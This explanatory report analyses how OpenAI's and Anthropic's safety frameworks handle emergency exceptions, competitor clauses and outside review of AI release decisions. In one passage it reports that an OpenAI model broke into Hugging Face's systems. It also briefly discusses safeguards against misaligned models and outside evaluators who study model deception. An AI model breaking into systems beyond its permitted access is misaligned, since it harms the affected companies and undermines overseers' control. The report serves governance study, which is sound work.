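# Emergency exceptions to AI safety sign-off and the case for outside review

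## What is a safety sign-off, and what counts as an emergency exception?

A safety sign-off is the decision that an AI model is safe enough for its next step, such as wider use by the developer's own staff or release to the public. The law or a developer's safety framework may require one. A safety framework is the developer's published rules for how it tests its most capable models and what protection they need. An emergency exception is permission to act before that decision, or without it, because someone judges that waiting would be more dangerous. People in this field use the word "emergency" loosely. It can mean a safety check done overnight instead of over a month, or no check at all.

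AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a planned release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### From test results to a decision

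Most frameworks are based on two questions, which *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes as two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has reached the capability threshold, the level at which it could enable extreme harm without safeguards (measures that limit misuse, theft or unintended behaviour). If it has, the developer asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to proceed.

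OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one company's procedure for this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests new models in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. To find out the most a determined attacker could get out of a model, staff test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best supporting tools they have. They collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts.

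For a model over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or narrower conditions of use. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

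OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level of ability, and during development too for a model at the "Critical" level. Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

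One model may need several sign-offs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by the company's own employees) and another before it reaches customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on review before internal deployment. An emergency can therefore arise well before a model reaches the public, when outsiders are unlikely to notice.

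### Advisory and binding sign-off

A sign-off is binding if a refusal stops the next step, and advisory if somebody else may go ahead despite the refusal or without asking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, and OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or the delegate makes the binding decision, which the board can reverse.

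A developer needs an exception only if the safety sign-off is binding. If a safety committee only advises, a chief executive who overrules it in a crisis breaks no rule and needs no exception, and the records may never mention an emergency. If the committee's approval were binding, the same act would either use a written emergency clause or be a violation. A framework without an emergency clause is therefore not necessarily strict, because the developer may have no binding check that would require an exception.

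A sign-off can be binding without being independent, because the executive responsible for the launch date can also be the person who gives the safety sign-off.

### Six acts that are easy to confuse

In an expedited review, the approving body does its ordinary work faster, and approval still comes before action. OpenAI's fast track, for instance, lets its advisory group process a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, already included a fast-track process for the group to use in "emergency scenarios."

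Under an emergency exception, people act first and get approval later or never. In a hypothetical case, a developer puts an unreviewed model into a flood-warning service on the night the approved model starts issuing false all-clears.

A waiver lifts a stated requirement in one case, whether or not the decision is urgent. For example, a safety committee might excuse a small update from a laboratory study because a nearly identical model passed it a month earlier. A waiver can also be an emergency exception, but only if the reason for it is that waiting would be dangerous. A developer that drops a test to meet a launch date has granted itself only a waiver, however urgent the date feels inside the company.

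An emergency restriction, by contrast, reduces the use of a model by pausing, withdrawing or limiting it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. One of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level.

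Changing the rule itself affects every later case. OpenAI announced alongside the August pause that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the procedure described above may already differ in detail. OpenAI presented its revisions as a tightening, but developers can also loosen their rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. A developer that relaxes a requirement and then releases a model under the new text has made no exception, so a count of its exceptions would not include the change.

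A plain breach occurs when someone breaks the rule without permission from anyone entitled to give it, such as a manager who opens a model to customers knowing that the required report is unfinished. Real events can be hard to classify. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, automatic filters that catch dangerous biological requests, were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Whether this was a breach depends on what Anthropic's rules required for this kind of use and whether someone with authority had decided to leave the filters off. If nobody made that decision, this was not an exception, because an exception has to be decided on.

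The label can matter legally because California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer therefore has some reason to write its exceptions into the framework beforehand, so that using one doesn't violate it.

### Stopping in a hurry and starting in a hurry

A developer that pauses a model by mistake can usually switch it back on. Caution still has drawbacks, and Help Net Security describes significant expense and delay to OpenAI's research from the stricter security standards. But a mistaken release may be impossible to correct. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers write frameworks partly for harms that may be instantaneous or irreversible and that typically give little warning. Publishing a model's weights, the numerical files that make up the model, is the extreme case because nobody can recall the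 copies that others have made.

This is why doubt normally favours stopping. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, teams that receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Similarly, under an ordinary sign-off, a developer may not release a model without evidence of adequate safeguards. An emergency exception reverses this by letting a model run while that evidence is still missing. The reasons for giving a duty officer wide power to halt a model therefore do not justify giving the same officer wide power to release one.

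The contrast weakens once people depend on the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and requests to the models were failing by 9:59 p.m., according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Mythos 5 was intended for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, according to the Estonian news site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Forsal.pl's Polish commentary *Anthropic wyłącza swoje najlepsze modele AI po wydaniu zakazu przez rząd USA* compared the effect on businesses built on Claude to losing production software, with client projects at a standstill, but gave no figures.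 The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A defender who loses a tool during an attack may suffer damage that restoring service later will not undo.

Pauses can also hold up safety research. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to its more secure systems, which suggests some of it was on hold too.

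Stopping and starting are even harder to tell apart when the restriction is itself a change to the model. A new filter or quick retraining is meant to reduce danger, but it also gives users an untested configuration. OpenAI treats a significant change in the conditions of use as a new deployment if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply, so a rushed repair may need its own sign-off.

### How an outsider can come in

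Outside review means examination by a person or body that the developer's management does not control, such as a regulator, a court or an independent evaluator. A board committee is a borderline case. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits above the chief executive, but it is part of the organisation whose decisions it oversees.

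Prior consent means that the outsider must agree before the developer acts, and no reply counts as a refusal. For example, a developer might have to get approval from a regulator's night desk before lending an unreviewed model to a power company. Requiring consent can guard against hasty restrictions as well as hasty releases. CNA reported that in October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge before halting a model.

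Immediate notice is a weaker requirement. The developer must tell the outsider at once what it is doing and why, but need not wait for an answer. The outsider can object while the exception is still in effect but cannot veto it. "Immediate" needs a specific time limit. The draft bill would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. That may be quick for a periodic inspection, but it would allow notice of a one-night emergency to arrive after the emergency had ended.

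After-the-fact review begins within a set time after the developer acts. It cannot prevent the first harm, but it can end an exception that is no longer justified, and it gives whoever makes the exception reason to expect questions. The reviewer will need a decision log, which is a dated record of who made the exception, on what evidence, for how long and with what result. A rule can combine forms of review, for example by requiring notice the same day and a full review within a month.

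An outside assessor can have access to a company without having the power to approve or block its decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, among them Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. As thezvi describes them, the terms let Apollo investigate and publish but give it no right to stop a launch.

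### Two invented cases

In Case A, a developer released a chat model six weeks ago after a full sign-off. On a Friday night, a researcher shows that a certain style of request gets the model to give dangerous help with a biological weapon, and the trick is spreading online. Engineers write a new filter in two hours. It blocks the trick in the few trials they have time for, but the usual tests would take five days, and nobody knows whether the filter opens another gap or turns away doctors with legitimate questions. The developer could withdraw the model, but several hospitals now rely on it daily. May the developer install the filter tonight?

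In Case B, a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and repairing software flaws. According to the Capabilities Report, the model exceeds the cyber threshold. The Safeguards Report is unfinished, and the approving body has not cleared the model for any use outside a sealed research environment. Attackers are disabling one water company after another through a flaw that the defenders cannot find. The defenders ask for the model, which might locate the flaw within hours. An ordinary review would take two more weeks, and an expedited review would take three days. The attackers could use the same skill if they stole access, and the developer has not seen how the model behaves on live networks. May the developer give the defenders the model?

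In Case A, the danger comes from the developer's own product, and the filter that would repair it lacks sign-off. The filter is meant as an emergency restriction, but deploying it may require an emergency exception. In Case B, the danger comes from someone else, and the model itself lacks sign-off. If the developer refuses to make an exception, it follows its own rules while the attack continues.

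## What exceptions do AI developers' safety frameworks allow?

Neither OpenAI's framework of April 2025 nor Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a clause for Case B, in which a developer would lend out an unreviewed model because waiting seems more dangerous. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for reviews. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had an emergency exception, but the 2026 policy does not. Both current documents allow the company to go ahead with weaker protection when a rival has been careless, even if there is no emergency.

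### OpenAI's fast track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a fast track for rare cases in which a severe risk develops rapidly, such as when staff learn something about a model's safety that calls for an urgent response. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests for dangerous abilities, could then ask the Safety Advisory Group to process its report urgently. Meanwhile, the group's chair was to coordinate with the company's leadership on any immediate response the risk required.

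In April 2025 OpenAI kept the clause almost word for word. It replaced "severe risk" with "risk of severe harm", which ties the trigger to the company's definition of severe harm. It also replaced the reference to the Preparedness team with "we", so the clause no longer specifies who may request the fast track.

The clause is about containing a danger. It calls for a response that will "address the risk", and OpenAI's worked example from 2023 ends with tighter limits on the model. OpenAI also still requires adequate safeguards before release during a fast track. OpenAI wrote the framework for risks that its own models' abilities create, and the attack on the water companies in Case B comes from elsewhere, so it would be a strained reading to say the clause covers lending them the model because that would also address a risk.

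OpenAI leaves most of the practical details open. "Urgently" has no deadline, so it could mean an hour or a week. The clause sets no minimum for evidence, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether staff may skip any tests or when an immediate reaction must end. The fast track speeds up the handling of a report, but if the report depends on a laboratory study that takes a month, the study will still take a month. In Case B the Safeguards Report is unfinished, so the advisory group would have no complete report to process, however quickly it met.

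Case A fits the 2025 framework better, though not mainly because of the fast track. OpenAI's list of ways to show that safeguards work includes the time the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its refusals), so a quick filter is part of normal upkeep. But OpenAI's security controls for High models call for a change-management process in which staff authorise, document, test and approve every modification before it goes live, with a way to roll it back. That requirement has no exemption for urgent repairs. An engineer who writes a filter in two hours and tries it a few times has tested it in some sense, and the framework doesn't define how much testing is enough.

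The advisory group is also supposed to prefer mild measures. In 2023 OpenAI called pausing deployment or development a last resort, though potentially necessary, and in the 2025 edition it asks the group for actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. In Case A this would favour the filter over withdrawing the model from the hospitals. That makes sense if the filter works, but it is dangerous to rely on the filter before anyone has had time to check.

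### Has the rewrite of August 2026 changed this?

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, it used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update, which suggests that the new edition had not yet appeared.

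In the 2025 edition of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The same edition requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The September announcement has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI apparently set out that standard separately, before it had finished rewriting the framework.

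The 2025 table requires a halt for Critical models and also omits an exemption from the 2023 version. Under the earlier text, OpenAI could continue "safety-enhancing development" on a model whose risk was too high for other work, even without an emergency. Under the 2025 table, a team that wanted to keep training a Critical model to repair it would have to argue that such work doesn't count as further development.

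### The end of the yearly drills

OpenAI's original 2023 framework recommended safety drills at least once a year, so that staff could practise their default responses to foreseeable emergencies and build what OpenAI called "muscle memory". The drills were also meant to test how well the organisation would withstand the pressures of its own business and culture.

According to the 2025 change log, OpenAI was deprioritising the drills, which would have tested the fast track. It would concentrate instead on a "more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards, which means having people attack the model to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is valuable for finding filters that fail, but it won't reveal that the advisory group's chair is unreachable when one does, or that the executive who must decide has promised a customer the model within days. OpenAI kept round-the-clock security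 staff in its list of controls, so it did not give up emergency response altogether.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published another set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

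As written, the release rule bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The document has no fast track, emergency exception or competitor clause, although it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the fast track. It also describes an incident response plan for detecting, investigating and containing safety failures. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it must write down the foreseeable conditions under which that acceptance might no longer hold. Staff facing Case A could compare the spreading trick with that list and decide sooner whether to restrict the model.

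The rule depends on OpenAI's judgement of what is "acceptable". OpenAI decides this holistically, using tests, expert opinion and other evidence, including market analyses and experience with other deployed models. A rival's careless release could therefore still influence that judgement.

### Anthropic's emergency passages

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, went further than anything OpenAI has written on the subject. Anthropic wrote that it could envisage substantially loosening its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would be useful in the defence. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with government authorities and would present its case publicly as far as it could.

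This was a full emergency exception, but the bar was very high. The attack on the water companies in Case B is serious but falls far short of an imminent global catastrophe, so Anthropic could not have used the passage to help them. Anthropic had to consult a government but did not need its consent. It did not specify which government, what evidence it would need, which restrictions it might loosen or when it would restore them.

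The 2023 policy also provided for a "safety emergency" involving a model already in use. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage. If Anthropic discovered that such a model was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found a "safety emergency", it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, and a detailed post-mortem would follow.

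That passage made new customers wait while Anthropic repaired a model whose protection had turned out to be inadequate, with a limited exception that let existing customers keep the model. Anthropic expected that it would seldom have to withdraw a model, because its safety margins left a buffer. Case A resembles this situation, with the hospitals as the existing customers, but there the developer had judged the model's abilities correctly and the safeguards failed. The LessWrong commentary described the passage's later replacement as slightly worse.

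Neither passage appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The change log has no record of the emergency exception, or of when or why it was removed. The log's summary of the October 2024 rewrite lists eleven notable changes, including new reports, new thresholds and a different testing schedule, but none of them concerns emergencies.

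Version 3.4 does implicitly allow Anthropic to depart temporarily, for any reason, from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports and explain itself afterwards. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. It undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards they describe or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later Risk Report. It also aims to keep lasting changes from adding much to the risk, but it does not extend that aim to temporary ones. A weekend without a filter would be compatible with this wording whether the cause was a demanding customer or an attack on a water company.

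### What happens when a rival is careless?

The 2023 OpenAI framework had no provision for competitors. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the lower risk levels and added a section on marginal risk, the extra danger one company's model adds when others have already released theirs. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and that the changes split safety and security experts.

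OpenAI's safety framework allows an exception if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. It must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

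The clause does not require urgency. It could apply even if the rival's model had been on the market for months and OpenAI had ample time for a full review. It also lowers the requirement for a whole area, such as cyberattack, so it is more like a rule change than an exception for one model. The change has no end date, so if the rival repaired its safeguards a month later, OpenAI would have no stated duty to raise its own again.

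The clause depends heavily on the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI doesn't define with a number or method. It also sets out a more careful comparison of safeguards than of models. High and Critical are broad bands, so a rival's system might be at the bottom of one while OpenAI's is at the top. An attacker who can already use the weaker system might gain a lot from a much better one, though little from another like it. The requirement not to increase overall risk should cover this case if OpenAI applies it honestly.

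Even without the clause, rivals influence OpenAI's ordinary sign-off. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect comparable models. A rival's release could make the group more willing to call existing safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements. OpenAI could then argue that it doesn't have to make a public acknowledgement.

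Public evidence about a rival's safeguards can also mislead, because developers have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. A rival that publishes little may be better protected than it looks, and a company that mistakes this secrecy for carelessness could lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

### From a footnote to the main structure

Anthropic moved towards the same idea in stages. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Under a footnote, however, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would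 add little risk in that case. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of danger and press the US government to regulate.

In the 2023 passage, Anthropic imagined loosening its rules to help stop a catastrophe. By 2025, its justification for loosening them was that a catastrophe had become likely anyway and Anthropic would add little to the risk. It also no longer planned to consult the government beforehand, but to lobby it afterwards.

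Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced the general commitment. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the July text of this appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in certain situations, each of which depends on the state of the competition.

One situation is when Anthropic has a clear lead. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty to wait ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. For example, if a rival announces a comparable model after Anthropic has waited three months, the duty ends that day, even though the safety argument is no stronger.

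Another situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or with such models on the way, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall protection and to delay as long as that takes. If even one of these competitors can't make that case, the promise to delay no longer applies. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at comparable or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

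Anthropic also sets a high threshold for "highly capable". The term applies only to models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or when AI progress roughly doubles its previous pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Neither promise to delay applies below that level.

OpenAI has a general requirement with an exception for careless rivals, whereas Appendix A commits Anthropic to delay only when rivals are far behind or uniformly careful. The exception in version 2.1 has therefore become the default. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it expects to maintain certain protections, such as its filters against biological weapons requests, whatever other companies do. But it says it "cannot commit to following" its wider recommendations for the industry on its own.

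If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, its Risk Report must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison influenced the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A decision that relies heavily on this argument also needs approval from higher up in the company. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not require its safeguards to remain better than the careless rival's.

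### Does a small addition to a large risk matter?

The argument for these clauses starts from the fact that no single developer controls the total risk. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue without strong protection, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. That could leave the world less safe than if the careful company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

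There is also a practical argument for letting a company relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a less protected model. People who want to misuse AI will choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Once that model is available, releasing a slightly better protected one of equal ability gives them little they don't already have, while withholding it deprives honest users. And if every company is known to match a careless release, the first to cut its safeguards gains less, just as a shop gains little from cutting prices when its neighbours promise to match them.

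The objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival releases a poorly protected model that creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Ten other developers respond by lowering their own safeguards, and each adds 0.1 percentage points:

1% + (10 × 0.1%) = 2%

The yearly risk has doubled to about 2% (1.99% if the risks are independent), although nobody except the original rival has added more than 0.1 percentage points. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 10% to about 18%.

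Each developer could truthfully report that its own contribution was small, and later developers could do so even more easily. If the risk starts at 1%, the first follower adds 0.1 percentage points, raising it by a tenth. By the time the tenth follower acts, the risk has reached 1.9%, and the same addition raises it by only about a twentieth. A developer that measures its effect against the current level of risk will treat everyone else's lapses as part of the baseline.

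The choice of baseline can change the decision. Suppose a company treats any increase in risk below 0.2 points as not meaningful. All ten developers may proceed if each applies that limit separately, but if they must share it, measuring from the risk just after the original release, only two may proceed before it is used up. OpenAI's clause refers to "overall risk" but does not specify a baseline, and no company can enforce a shared limit on the other nine.

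The same numbers also give the defence some support. If one of the ten developers holds back alone, it bears the whole commercial cost of its restraint, and the yearly risk falls only from 2% to 1.9%. The risk would fall to 1% if all ten held back. Each therefore has a reason to proceed, even though together they would be better off if none did. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Anthropic uses the same term for its own position.

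Suppose also that a careful developer stays in the race and does enough safety research to lower the total risk by 0.15 percentage points. Its participation would then reduce the risk by 0.05 points overall. This is the most favourable case for a competitor clause, but ten companies cannot all claim the same benefit. If their research overlaps and their combined work lowers the risk by only 0.15 points, the total is still 1.85%. A developer that justifies weaker safeguards by the good it does with its position should therefore have to show what would be lost if it alone dropped out.

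Both companies acknowledge the danger of a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safeguards because the others have. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival is meant to prevent this, but it works only in part because the minimum it sets depends on the least careful developer. If every developer scored 90 on a hypothetical measure of safeguards and one dropped to 40, the requirement would keep the others above 40 but allow them all to drop to 41.

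*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI worries that other companies will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate countermeasures. On balance, though, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That seems right for promises a developer would certainly break, but it is less clear for those it would probably keep, at some sacrifice, if it had not allowed itself an exception. A company that abandons an unconditional rule has to break its word in public, and the prospect of that embarrassment may be enough to make it keep the rule for a while.

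### How the documents compare

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI write their own rules, which may also include such clauses. "Silent" means the document contains no provision of that kind.

| Document | Expedited review | Emergency exception | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Fast track for a rapidly developing severe risk | Silent | Silent |
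| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Fast track, almost unchanged | Silent | May lower required safeguards on three conditions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Silent, but refers to the appendix with the fast track | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Silent | Silent, though it may report temporary deviations afterwards | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations; extra duties when it relies on marginal risk |

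### Lending a model to a few trusted users

A developer in Case B may not need an exception. In 2023 OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties could reduce its risk to a permitted level. The 2025 framework develops this idea as "trust-based access". The developer argues that the people who receive the model will not use it to cause severe harm, citing identity checks, established customer relationships and limits on use.

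Anthropic similarly plans to exempt vetted users from its automatic filters. Since October 2024, its change log has also listed two sets of requirements. General release required a model to withstand intensive red-teaming, while internal use, safety testing and access for sufficiently trusted users required access controls and monitoring.

The water companies' defenders are a small, identifiable group with an obvious reason to want the model. A developer could ask its approving body for an expedited review to clear the model for them alone, for two weeks. The reviewers would need to establish only that these engineers are who they claim to be and that nobody can steal the model from them, whereas for a public release they would have to show that the safeguards can withstand every malicious user.

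They would still have to consider what the model might do by itself on a live network. OpenAI treats a misaligned model, one that causes harm without anyone asking it to, as a separate danger with its own safeguards, including limits on internet access and a requirement that a person approve each action. In Case B the developer could let the model search for the flaw in a copy of the water company's software and leave every change to the real system to human engineers. The review would still take three days, during which the attackers could disable more water companies.

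## Who can make an exception, and must anyone outside the company agree?

OpenAI's chief executive can deploy a model without the safety committee's agreement, and the company's frameworks do not require consent from anyone outside. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, but in 2025 its executives had to inform the trust of a release and did not need its permission. Both companies have started bringing in outside assessors. Published accounts of these arrangements describe access and reports, but no power to stop an urgent release.

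### The chief executive's decision at OpenAI

If OpenAI faced Case B, it would have to decide whether to lend its unreviewed model to the water companies' defenders. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. The group's chair, who is appointed by the company's leadership, makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI sets no conditions on who can be the delegate, so the chief executive could in principle name the head of the team that wants to lend the model.

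The group has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That could matter in an emergency, when an engineer might argue that lending a model to a few defenders for two weeks isn't a deployment.

But leadership may also decide without the group, even when there is no emergency, missed deadline or stated reason. This goes much further than preventing a committee from blocking a decision by never finishing its work, which would be reasonable.

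The requirement for adequate safeguards still applies, so a chief executive would break the framework by going ahead on the grounds that the safeguards were insufficient but the attack was worse. However, because the chief executive makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, they could judge the safeguards sufficient for six known engineers over two weeks without breaking the framework, even with the Safeguards Report unfinished.

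The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information from leadership. Since September 2024, it has also had the authority to delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices* promises the full board periodic briefings. These powers are useful only if the directors know what is happening. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but sets no deadline for telling it of a particular decision, so an exception could be over before the next briefing.

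How much the board could undo would depend on how OpenAI had shared the model. The board could have the defenders' access cut off on Monday if they were using the model on OpenAI's computers, but if OpenAI had given them a copy of the weights, the board could only ask for the copy back.

For European purposes, OpenAI also gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of risk under its Frontier Governance Framework. That company is part of the same corporate group, so its directors' oversight isn't outside review either.

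### Safety reviews between stages

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the results of its safety reviews before internal and external deployment "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

The word "may" appears to give the group a smaller role than it has in the 2025 framework, under which it examines the reports for every covered deployment. Covered deployments include systems that only employees use, if those systems can act with some independence and substantially extend what OpenAI's models can do. The two accounts are compatible if staff can clear routine cases alone but must refer the most capable models to the group. But if the staff who want to proceed also choose which cases to refer, they may in practice decide whether anyone questions them.

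Reviewing a model in stages could make an emergency easier to handle. If the model in Case B had already passed the review for internal deployment, its developer would have weeks of records of how it behaved when employees used it. The remaining questions would mostly concern the water company's network and the people receiving access.

OpenAI also wants to introduce a sign-off during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for it.

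Such a rule would create new pressure to hurry, because the model is already training and each day of waiting leaves expensive computers idle. That cost could be a reason for a waiver but not for an emergency exception. OpenAI will have to decide who may let training continue while the documentation is incomplete. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August may also change the decision rights described above.

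### Anthropic's executives and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on deployment. If they decided to deploy a model, they had to share their decision and the supporting report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't have to wait for a reply.

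According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust is better described as independent of Anthropic's management than as independent of Anthropic. The trustees don't work for management or profit from a launch, so they have more distance from a decision than the executives who make it. But they are part of Anthropic's structure and rely on the company for most of what they know about its models. Whether their involvement counts as outside review depends on how independent the reviewer has to be.

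The trustees' main power is also too slow for an emergency. If they disapproved of a release, they could eventually elect different directors, but the model would already have been released. Advance notice is more useful, provided it arrives early enough for the trustees to get advice. If they receive a long technical report an hour before the launch, they can question the urgency but have little time to check the tests.

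Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 2025 procedure is not a reliable guide to what its executives must do today. When it introduced the new version, the company said that outside experts would review its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, with few or no redactions. Such a review could uncover a poor justification for an exception, but it could not prevent an exception made over a weekend and reported later.

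### Would an exception leave a trace?

OpenAI promises to document the reports that its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. However, OpenAI's framework does not include a promise to record the chief executive's reasons when he or she decides without the group. Decisions that bypass the group are therefore likely to be less well documented than ordinary reviews.

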